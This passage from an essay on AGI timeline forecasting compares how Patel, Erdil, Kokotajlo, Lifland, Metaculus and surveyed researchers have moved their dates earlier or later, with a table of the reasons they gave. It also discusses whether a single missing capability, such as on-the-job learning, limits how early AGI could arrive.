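Dwarkesh Patel was the best-known person to expect AGI later because of a single missing skill, so his change of mind is the most relevant to the idea of a last capability. In November 2026, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models are less productive at work because they can't learn.

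These views are consistent only if something else has changed. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by 2032. If superintelligence needs that ability, it can't be more likely to arrive by 2030 than the ability is. So he must now either expect AI to learn on the job sooner, perhaps because AI will help solve the problem, or think that AI could become superintelligent without that ability.

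Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", so Erdil's date may have moved earlier by more than ten years. However, the title may not reflect his median accurately, and it may refer to something other than full automation.

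### Counting the revisions

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date earlier five times and later four times. Lifland had moved his earlier six times and later twice, not counting a trivial change in January 2026. Both have since moved their dates earlier again. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier overall, although individual forecasters sometimes revised to later dates.

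The next table sets the main slips beside the main moves in the other direction.

| Forecast | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **Later** | | |
| AI researchers asked in 2016 and 2019 | 2062 to 2076 | None, and the definition changed |
| Metaculus, general AI, 2025 | July 2031 to November 2033 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025–January 2026 | 2027 to December 2030 | Gaps between benchmarks and real work; slower progress |
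| Lifland, April–November 2025 | 2031 to 2035 | Changes to the model; AI tools slowing programmers down |
| Patel, by June 2025 | Later, by an unstated amount | AI can't learn on the job |
| **Earlier** | | |
| AI researchers, 2022–2024 | 2060 to 2042 | None |
| Metaculus, general AI, January–October 2026 | November 2033 to November 2030 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | About 1.5 years | Faster progress in coding |
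| Kokotajlo and Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI speeding up AI research |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI improving AI |

Of the five slips, only Patel's was attributed to a particular missing capability. The employee 80,000 Hours quotes is a similar case, since he was disappointed by models' progress on messy tasks, but he gave no date. Some Metaculus forecasters may also have had memory or robotics in mind. The table can't show how common such reasons are among people who didn't publish their reasons.

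In Wave 8 of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Their answers could fill this gap, but the published highlights include the panelists' dates and not their answers to this question.

The moves to earlier dates are hard to explain if forecasters think of human-level AI as a list of independent capabilities. In the five-capability example, the date moves only a year earlier even if one capability arrives immediately, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts a year and a half earlier because of faster progress in coding alone. They think AI that is good at coding and research will shorten the wait for every other capability, including whichever turns out to be hardest.
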